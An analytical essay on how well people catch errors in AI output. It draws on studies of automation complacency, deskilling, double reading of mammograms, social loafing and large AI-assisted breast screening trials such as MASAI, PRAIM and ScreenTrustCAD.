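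With those values, consider a worker who would catch half of the AI's errors at full effort, and for whom doing a task by hand costs 2.5 units. This worker stops checking altogether once the AI is right more than 87.5% of the time. The institution would want some checking until the AI was right about 98.4% of the time. Between those two points, the worker's choice makes sense by their own standards, but the institution gets less checking than it wants. The numbers are illustrative, and professional pride or the risk of dismissal would narrow the gap.

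Some experimental evidence supports this. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much of people's overreliance on AI to poor incentives, and finds that better-targeted bonuses improved the combined performance of people and AI. But the bonuses made the work more mentally demanding, reduced the number of tasks people completed, and could lead them to rely less on an AI that was clearly better than they were.

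The experiments with gauges and recruiters seem to involve different kinds of neglect. Parasuraman's participants with steady software could have caught more failures with little loss elsewhere, which suggests a real lapse. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew their AI's accuracy and had practised with it. They had good reason to check the 85% accurate AI less than the 75% accurate one, and their most damaging mistake was overruling it too often. So their lower catch rate is poor evidence of complacency, though it is good evidence that people catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors.

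### Does skill fade as well?

A reviewer who has been neglecting an AI's output can start checking it properly right away if they still know how. If they have lost the skill or never learned it, better pay and reminders won't be enough.

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding adenomas at the end of 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

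The fall of six percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń's group also adjusted for differences in the patients' age and sex. But nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using AI, and other things changed at the same time. Critics noted that the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

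The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which was also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. Randomised trials have usually found that such programs increase detection. If the AI was helping here too, something else must have lowered detection, such as a change in the patients or the workload. A large loss of skill could also have lowered it, but these doctors were experienced and three months is a short time to lose that much skill. They may just have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less actively when it was off.

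Budzyń's study measures how well doctors search without AI, which is similar to reviewing AI output but not the same skill. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas alone would probably also find fewer of those that the AI misses. To test this directly, researchers would need to record the AI's misses and track what share of them the same doctors catch over time.

Beginners who use AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

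The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code), so the quiz is a closer test of review skill than the colonoscopy study, although participants answered questions about code instead of reviewing an AI's work. The quiz came straight after a single session, so it is weak evidence of what people would know after months of practice. Some AI users asked for explanations as well as code and scored much better than those who had the AI do the whole task, but they may have been keener to learn in the first place.

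Neither study varied how reliable the AI was. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that skill would fade faster with a better AI. In its model, people gain skill when they work through a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose it on cases where they let the AI do the work. To keep their skill, they have to stay actively engaged in at least *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*) of their cases, where *π* is the share of cases in which the AI fails, *φ* is the rate at which people learn from those failures, and *γ* is the rate at which disuse erodes skill. As failures become rarer, the required share of engaged cases approaches 100%. The paper's estimate for radiology is already above 90%.

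This conclusion depends heavily on what people learn from checking correct outputs. The paper considers the possibility that they learn something, and finds that the required share still rises as the AI improves unless a correct output teaches as much as a failure. But the rise can be much smaller. Suppose that working through a failure builds skill ten times as fast as disuse erodes it:

| AI failure rate | Share of cases needing active work, if only failures teach | Share needed if a correct output teaches a tenth as much |
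|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 41% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% |

With even this modest amount of learning from correct outputs, the required share never goes above 50%. A radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer probably learns something from every case, including the many that the AI gets right, while one who only glances at the answer and agrees may learn almost nothing. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also shows in a model that AI help can lower productivity once the effects on people's skill are included. However, how quickly real reviewers gain and lose skill remains largely unmeasured.

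## Does a second human reader catch what the first one misses?

The obvious way to catch errors that one reviewer misses is to have another person check the same output. In double reading, two people judge the same mammogram, and the screening programme has a rule for settling disagreements. Many European programmes double read every mammogram, while American clinics usually rely on one reader, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*.

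Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, describe how this works in Norway. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If both give only 1s, the woman goes back to routine screening. If either gives a 2 or higher, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall her, and consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. The figures for 487,118 women screened from 2006 to 2017 were:

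| Who gave a score of 2 or higher | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither radiologist | 437,096 | 0 | 0 |
| One radiologist | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 |
| Both radiologists | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 |

One of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal in 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers that the programme found. If those misses were split evenly between the two, a single reader would have missed about 350 of the cancers, or 12%.

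### The gain and the cost

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what the second reader added in 99,013 Dutch screening mammograms. Neither reader knew the other's decision, and the programme recalled a woman if either reader flagged her mammogram. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

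The second reader therefore increased the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of recalls by 21%. Each extra cancer came with about 6.5 false alarms, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found. This increase is expected because the first reader has already found most of the obvious cancers. 6.5 is still far fewer than the 24 or 156 false alarms per extra cancer in the American estimates for CAD.

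Finding one more cancer took about 1,200 extra readings. A screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that paid for the radiologists. If half of the radiologists' share paid for the second reader, the extra readings cost less than €4,000 per extra cancer, not counting follow-up tests for the 530 healthy women. A shortage of radiologists may be a bigger obstacle to second readings than the cost.

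The extra cancers may also have been less dangerous on average. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found, and some of these might never have caused harm. Coolen and colleagues also point out that readers might behave differently when working alone. If the first readers took less care because someone else would look, the study overstates what a second reader adds.

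### Why two readers still miss the same cases

Suppose each of two readers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%. If they always miss the same errors, the second reader adds nothing and 20% still get through. In general, when each reader misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). If each reader misses 20% and the correlation is 0.5, both will miss 12%.

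Two readers can miss the same errors without influencing each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose 80 of 100 errors are easy to see and 20 are hard. If each reader misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, each misses 20 in total. Thirteen errors get past both readers, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

This matters as AI improves, because the easy errors may disappear first. In the example, the first reader misses 20 errors and the second catches seven of them. If only the 20 hard errors remained, the first reader would miss 16 and the second would catch about three of those.

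The Norwegian results suggest that real readers share blind spots. If the two radiologists' misses were unrelated, the figures in the table would imply that each missed 13% of the visible cancers and both missed 1.7%, or about 52 cancers. But 735 women whom both had scored as normal developed an interval cancer within two years. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram. At that rate, about 150 to 180 of these women would have had a visible cancer that both radiologists missed. The reviewers in such studies know they are looking for a cancer, so some of these cancers may have been too faint for anyone to notice at the time.

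*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) found an even smaller effect among 106,093 women in the Netherlands. One radiologist missed 36% of the cancers that came to light within about two years, and two radiologists missed 31%. If their misses had been unrelated, two would have missed 13%. Many of the missed cancers were probably invisible at the time of screening, so more readers wouldn't have caught them. The second reader could also see the first reader's opinion, but tried not to look at it before deciding.

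The choice of second reader also mattered. The eight radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and two specialists in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. Duijm's group calculated that replacing the second radiologist with two radiographers, the staff who take the images, would raise sensitivity from 68.6% to 75.2%. The radiographers may have noticed different things from the radiologists, but the calculation also assumed that the programme would recall everyone they flagged, which raised the recall rate from 1.36% to 1.96%.

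Two readers could also miss the same cases because both are tired by the time they reach them, but the British trial of reading order found no benefit from having them read a batch in opposite orders.

### Should the second reader see the first decision?

A second reader who knows that a colleague judged a mammogram normal may be reluctant to object. To test this, a Dutch programme alternated every month from 2009 to 2011 between showing the second reader the first one's decision and hiding it. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. As Coolen and colleagues recount, Klompenhouwer's group found that hiding the first decision raised sensitivity but also led to more recalls.

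Sensitivity was 83% when the second reader did not know the first decision and 76% when they did. The recall rate was also higher, at 3.3% compared with 2.8%. About one in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, roughly the same as for other recalls, so the second readers who saw the first decision had apparently been holding back useful objections. However, the months were not randomly assigned, and the difference in the number of cancers found could be due to chance.

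An experiment outside medicine had a similar result. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, asked 198 people to work in pairs and look for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also better at comparing two pieces of information than at tasks that required analysis, so a second check may work better for an AI's quotations than for its reasoning.

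### Settling disagreements

Recalling a woman whenever either reader flags her scan is simple, but it keeps both readers' false alarms. Other programmes settle disagreements with a third reader or a consensus discussion. In Dublin, a panel of three to five radiologists reviewed the 1.3% of screenings on which two readers disagreed, and recalled only 40% of those women, AuntMinnie reported. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes similar results at a unit in Northern Ireland, which discussed 815 disagreements over two years and recalled 312 women, of whom 40 had cancer.

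Such procedures may miss few cancers. In Duijm's study, recalling every woman the radiologists disagreed about, instead of discussing her case, would have added 25 recalls and found two more cancers. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* that a third reader could reduce recalls for low-suspicion findings without reducing the number of cancers detected.

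Radiologists can still overrule a reader who was right when they discuss a case. In Norway, they decided after discussion not to recall 30,242 women, and 117 of them developed an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screenings. That is 3.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 among women whom both readers scored as normal. Some of these cancers may have been in a different place from the spot under discussion, or may have appeared later. Even if all 117 were visible at screening, recalling all 30,242 women would have meant about 260 recalls for each of these cancers.

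### CAD in place of the second reader

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports CADET II, a trial of whether one reader with computer-aided detection could match two readers. Fiona Gilbert's group recruited 31,057 women at three English centres and randomly assigned most of them to have their mammograms read both ways. If the two readers disagreed, a third reader or another pair decided, according to NEJM Clinician.

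The researchers counted 227 cancers among the 28,204 women whose mammograms were read both ways. Double reading found 199 of them (87.7%) and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, so roughly 140 more women were recalled with CAD.

The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, but often different ones. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, reports that both methods found 170 of the 227 cancers. Only double reading found another 29, and only the reader with CAD found the other 28. Double reading was better at finding cancers that distorted the surrounding tissue, Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* reported. CAD marked only half of those, but it marked every cancer that appeared as tiny calcium deposits.

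CADET II compared CAD with two readers, while the large American studies compared it with one unaided reader, so their results may not conflict. Double reading finds 4% to 13% more cancers than single reading, according to Cardiovascular Business. If that was true in CADET II, one unaided reader would have found between 176 and 191 of the cancers, and CAD would have added between seven and 22. A gain of seven would be proportionally about the same as the uncertain gain in the 2007 American study, but a gain of 22 would be hard to reconcile with the 2015 study, in which sensitivity was slightly lower with CAD.

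The percentages aren't comparable either. Since 170, 29 and 28 add up to 227, the trial counted only cancers that at least one method found. The American studies also counted cancers that were discovered later, which lowered their sensitivity figures.

The readers and their habits may explain some of the remaining difference. The English readers, who included eight specially trained technologists, recalled fewer than 4% of women, while the American clinics recalled 8% to 13%. Readers who recall so few women probably pass over more doubtful spots, so a correct mark has more chance to change their decision. Readers in a trial may also have followed the intended procedure more strictly, as Fenton suggested. Both explanations are plausible, but CADET II did not test them.

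CADET II is reasonable evidence that a programme with two readers could have replaced one of them with CAD, though with more false alarms. The systematic review found no other study good enough to include in its main analysis, so the evidence for replacement comes largely from one trial.

### People may check less when they share the job

People often put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 48 students working alone and 48 pairs flew a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than students working alone.

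If the two people in each pair had watched independently, together they should have missed only about 0.6 of the six events. But the co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilots could press the buttons. Skitka's experiment is therefore better evidence about busy crews than about a second person whose only job is to check.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants work in a simulated chemical plant, where they could check each of 144 automated decisions against the raw data while doing two other tasks. People who were solely responsible fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those who thought a partner was also checking fully checked 85. Between them, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

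Two people who each checked 85 of the 144 decisions at random would cover about 119 between them. So the pairs fell short because each person checked fewer decisions, not because both skipped the same ones. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for pairs.

A team may catch more failures than one person if each member is held individually accountable. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who expected only their team's results to be evaluated found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their teams' combined results were no better than one person's. People who expected feedback on their own performance found about as many failures as people working alone, so their teams did better than individuals.

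The first checker's accuracy also matters. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects.

*Lean back or lean in?* replaced the first person with a robot. Its 42 participants inspected 320 images of circuit boards containing 96 defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which the robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

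The two groups spent about the same time on each board and looked at about the same area, so any loss of attention was not visible in how they searched. But the evidence for a loss is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The experiment also doesn't show that sharing the job was the cause. When people worked after the robot, they saw no unmarked defects for three quarters of the session, so the prevalence effect could have produced the same result.

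The second check was still useful. The robot and the person together missed about two of the 96 defects, assuming people left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone missed about a fifth of all the defects.

### Adding a second reviewer to a good AI

In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the best AI had an error rate of 1%. Its reviewer caught 40% of the errors but overturned 2% of the correct outputs, which was worse than no review. The table shows what would happen with a second, equally good reviewer if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated:

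| Procedure | Errors missed | New errors | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| Two reviewers, change the output if either objects | 36 | 392 | 428 |
| Two reviewers, change it only if both object | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| Two reviewers, discussion settles 90% of disagreements correctly | 41 | 43 | 84 |

Acting on either reviewer's objection works in screening because a recall only leads to more tests, which usually clear a healthy woman. If an objection changes the output directly, the same rule nearly doubles the number of spoiled outputs. Requiring both reviewers to object avoids almost all of that damage but catches only 16 errors.

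Discussion catches 59 errors, but the reviewers have to settle 436 disagreements, most of them about correct outputs. If they settled only 80% of them correctly, about 127 errors would remain, which is again worse than no review. So discussion will not help much unless the reviewers can work out who is right, for instance by looking up a source.

Like a single reviewer, a second reviewer has to do more work per error caught as the AI improves. With the 5% AI, where each reviewer catches 80% of errors, the second reviewer has to check 125 outputs for each further error caught. With the 1% AI, the second reviewer has to check about 420. Both figures would be higher if the two reviewers tended to miss the same errors, or if the second checked less carefully because the first had already checked.

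An employer can limit those losses by choosing a second reviewer with different expertise, hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second, and recording separately what each one catches and misses.

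## Why did newer AI improve breast screening when computer-aided detection did not?

In 2021, researchers in Sweden and Germany began three large studies of newer detection software. Engineers chose the image features that older CAD programs looked for, whereas the newer programs learned to recognise cancer from large collections of mammograms. The newer programs also score how suspicious the whole mammogram is, instead of only marking spots. A clinic can use that score for triage, deciding how much human attention each case gets.

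### MASAI: one reader for most women

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth at each score. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the others (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

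The readers could see the score from the start. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but the researchers told the readers to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading. The readers were also told to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | Double reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
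| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms. They detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with double reading. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

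Interval cancers are the stricter test, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't always mean that fewer dangerous ones are missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Under the trial's plan, AI would count as non-inferior if the results ruled out an increase of 20% or more. They narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This is good evidence that cutting the reading by almost half did not lead to many more interval cancers, but it does not prove that AI prevented any.

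The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Gommers's group calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the total was 65 higher with AI. Chance may explain part of the difference, and the rest are probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused harm. Finding such cancers raises sensitivity whether or not it helps the women. If the readers with AI had found the same 338 cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

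The types of cancer found with AI are a mixed sign. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue and 33 were invasive cancers of the lowest grade, so some might never have become dangerous. But low-grade DCIS, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Readers with AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six for double reading.

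### Did MASAI's readers rely on the AI too much?

The AI's benefit seems to have grown during the trial, when it should have shrunk if the radiologists had relaxed as they got used to the AI. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without among the first 80,033 women. Subtracting those women from the final results leaves rates of about 7.2 with AI and 4.5 without among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more.

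These later rates are based on only about 150 cancers, though, so chance could explain the change. Part of the wider gap also comes from a lower rate in the group without AI, and learning to use the AI can't explain that lower rate.

Hernström's group showed readers the risk scores partly to influence them. If readers knew how common cancer was among the cases they were reading, they might recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers among women with high scores. The researchers call this a "beneficial bias", and it amounts to deliberate use of the prevalence effect. Al-Bazzaz's group expected readers to miss more cancers among low-risk cases. MASAI's total number of interval cancers can't rule that out, because better reading of high-risk cases could have offset the extra misses.

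The readers did not follow the AI blindly. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the highest-risk group. If none of the other 400 had cancer, recalling them all would have increased false alarms by about half.

### PRAIM: an alert after the first judgment

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. The study, known as PRAIM, was observational, so nobody randomly assigned women or radiologists to AI. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the software. Bunk is Vara's chief technology officer, according to the company's *PRAIM*.

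Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each could use either an ordinary image viewer or Vara's. The AI influenced readers who used Vara's viewer in two ways:

- It tagged the least suspicious mammograms, 57% of the total, as normal. Readers could see this tag in their list of cases before opening the images.
- It singled out the most suspicious 1.5% but at first kept this from the reader. If the reader judged one of these mammograms normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the reader could then change the judgment or keep it.

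At least one reader used Vara's viewer for 260,739 of the women. The program rated 3,959 of their mammograms as highly suspicious and showed the alert for 2,233 of those. Readers accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in writing that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, since a second radiologist also read every mammogram and might have flagged some of them. Still, the program found one cancer for about every 11 alerts, whereas older CAD made thousands of false marks for each extra cancer it could have found.

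Readers rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it is not yet clear how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann's group planned to find out, and to count interval cancers, after two to three years of follow-up, but does not appear to have published the results.

In PRAIM, the adjusted cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without. More than half of the gain was DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Without data on interval cancers, PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI that the extra detections helped women.

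The adjustment matters because some radiologists read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to the ordinary one for the rest. The ordinary viewers had a zoom function that Vara's lacked for part of the study, and using the same viewer as their colleagues made consensus discussions easier. Switching put more of the suspicious mammograms, and so more cancers, in the control group.

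In the unadjusted figures, detection was only about 8% higher with AI. Eisemann's group adjusted the figures by giving more weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal. As a check, they ran the same analysis on a placebo comparison, where AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. The adjustment seems reasonable, but the size of the gain depends heavily on it.

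### Did readers skim the mammograms tagged normal?

Readers using Vara's viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal, 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert, and 99 seconds on one rated highly suspicious. The short readings don't prove carelessness, because mammograms with nothing suspicious on them are quicker to read anyway. Eisemann's group could not measure reading times in the ordinary viewing software, so they can't show how long the same cases would have taken without the tag.

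The number of cancers that readers found is a more worrying sign. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891 women whose mammograms the program had tagged normal. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 women whose mammograms the program had classed as normal. At the control group's rate, readers in the AI group would have found 36. A gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 20.

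But the choice of viewer could also explain the gap. A case counted in the AI group only if at least one radiologist submitted the report from Vara's viewer. A radiologist who opened a tagged mammogram there and noticed something odd had good reasons to switch to the ordinary viewer before submitting the report. If the other reader also used an ordinary viewer, any cancer would count towards the control group.

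This is only a possibility, because Eisemann's group documented switching in response to the tag, not to a suspicious spot. But if only seven of the control group's 25 cancers had moved across in this way, the true rates in the two groups would have been almost equal. The radiologists who preferred the ordinary viewers may also have been better at finding faint cancers. The main results adjust for differences between readers, but these raw counts do not.

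Other figures suggest that readers still examined the tagged cases. They sent 5.2% of them to a consensus discussion in the AI group and 5.1% in the control group, and recalled 1.2% and 1.1% of the women, respectively. If readers in the AI group had barely looked, they should have flagged fewer cases as suspicious. However, for more than half of the women in that group, only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer. The other reader, who had not seen the AI's results, may have flagged many of the suspicious cases.

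Even if readers did skim the tagged cases, few detections depended on reading them. When Eisemann's group recalculated the results as if nobody had read the tagged mammograms in the AI group, the gain in detection fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and the recall rate was 15% lower than in the control group.

Reading the tagged mammograms led to 20 cancer diagnoses and 1,885 false alarms, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer, compared with about six in the whole AI group. Readers in Vara's viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged mammogram, so reading every case twice comes to roughly 170 hours for each cancer found. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably spend that time on the other mammograms. But the calculation doesn't account for cancers that both the AI and the readers missed, which more careful reading might have caught.

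Esperanza Elías-Cabot's group in Spain tested this approach in practice against ordinary double reading, as Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. In the new procedure, no radiologist read the mammograms that Transpara rated low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Among 31,301 women, the procedure cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so there were about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. That ratio is close to the one for adding a second human reader in the Dutch study by Coolen and colleagues.

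### ScreenTrustCAD: radiologists who doubted the AI

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used AI as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists judged each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the case went to a consensus discussion if either of them or the AI flagged it. The radiologists in the discussion could see what the AI had found.

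Two radiologists and the AI all judged the same women, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and led to 4% fewer recalls. All three together did better than two radiologists.

The consensus discussion may have kept the AI from helping as much as it could have. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers 5,480 flagged women, of whom radiologists recalled 1,348 after discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer. The last column is the product of the two.

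| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Had cancer, among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Radiologists gave the AI's judgment too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They were three times as likely to recall a woman when one colleague had flagged her as when only the AI had, yet the women they recalled on the AI's flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. They also recalled most of the women whom two radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and nearly all of those recalls were false alarms.

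The high rate of cancer among women recalled after the AI flagged them does not prove that the radiologists should have recalled more of them. Suppose the AI alone flags 1,000 women, ten of whom have a tumour that is easy to see once pointed out, and the rest have no cancer. A panel that recalls 46 women, including those ten, will find cancer in 22% of them and miss none. Recalling more women would only add false alarms. Dembrower's group also mentions that the signs of cancer in these mammograms may have been less obvious to a radiologist. To find out how many cancers the panels dismissed, the researchers need to count those that appeared later, which they had not yet done when they published these results.

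### What happened to the women whom radiologists did not recall?

Radiologists in Aberdeen treated the AI's flags in much the same way. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, in which an AI program called Mia checked the mammograms of 10,889 women after the usual double reading. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had not recalled. On a second look, radiologists recalled 55 of them (4.1%) and found 11 cancers (20% of those recalled). Both percentages are close to those for AI-only flags in ScreenTrustCAD.

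Radiologists took 30 seconds or less for 63% of the second looks. They explained more than half of their dismissals by saying that the breast had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram. This reasoning may often be right, but some cancers grow slowly. Data on interval cancers are not yet available for GEMINI either.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on dismissed cancers because it used old mammograms and the researchers knew what happened to the women over more than three years. The team, from the NHS, Google and several universities, took 45,602 mammograms that two people had originally read and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Working in pairs, 22 readers then settled the cases that needed discussion.

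Before the discussions, the AI seemed able to find many cancers earlier. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the women who later developed an interval cancer and 34% of those whose cancer was found at the next screening, compared with 15% and 13% for two human readers. Most of this advantage disappeared after the discussions. With AI, 9% of the women in the first group and 8% in the second were finally recalled, compared with about 6% of each group with two human readers.

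The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, but they also correctly overruled it on 2,307 healthy women. They therefore caught 74% of the 3,124 false alarms they reviewed, one of the few direct measures of a catch rate in breast screening. Accepting the AI's judgment in all these cases would have meant about 25 more false alarms for each extra woman with cancer. That is close to Kerlikowske's estimate of 24 for older CAD, although the cancers here came from long follow-up and some may have been impossible to see at the time.

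The AI also flagged some women who had cancer but marked the wrong places. Warren's group knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked only the wrong places. Recalling these women might not have led to a diagnosis. If the 36 don't count as useful warnings, the number of false alarms from accepting the AI's judgment rises to more than 40 for each cancer it had correctly located.

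Distrust may explain some of the dismissals. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. But readers also had earlier mammograms for three quarters of the 93 women, which the AI did not examine, and they often said that these had changed their decision.

A small experiment also suggests that distrust of machines is not the whole explanation. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that an AI first reader had correctly flagged, seven when they knew the first reader was an AI and six when they did not. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect of distrust, but readers apparently dismiss some subtle cancers even when they don't know that an AI flagged them.

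### Better software, a better procedure or an easier comparison?

By early 2026, several other studies had found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that after a Danish programme introduced AI, detection rose and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women screened. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study that tested AI support for radiologists who read mammograms without a second reader.

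| Study | How the programme used AI | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | Cancers per 1,000 with AI | Change in recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Triage to one or two readers, plus marks | 5.0 | 6.4 | Up 8% (not significant) |
| PRAIM | Normal tag, plus an alert after reading | 5.7 | 6.7 | Down 2.5% (not significant) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | AI in place of one of two readers | 4.5 | 4.7 | Down 4% |
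| GEMINI | Extra check after double reading | 9.7 | 10.7 | Up 11% |
| Spanish study | No human reading of low-risk cases | 6.3 | 7.3 | Up 15% |
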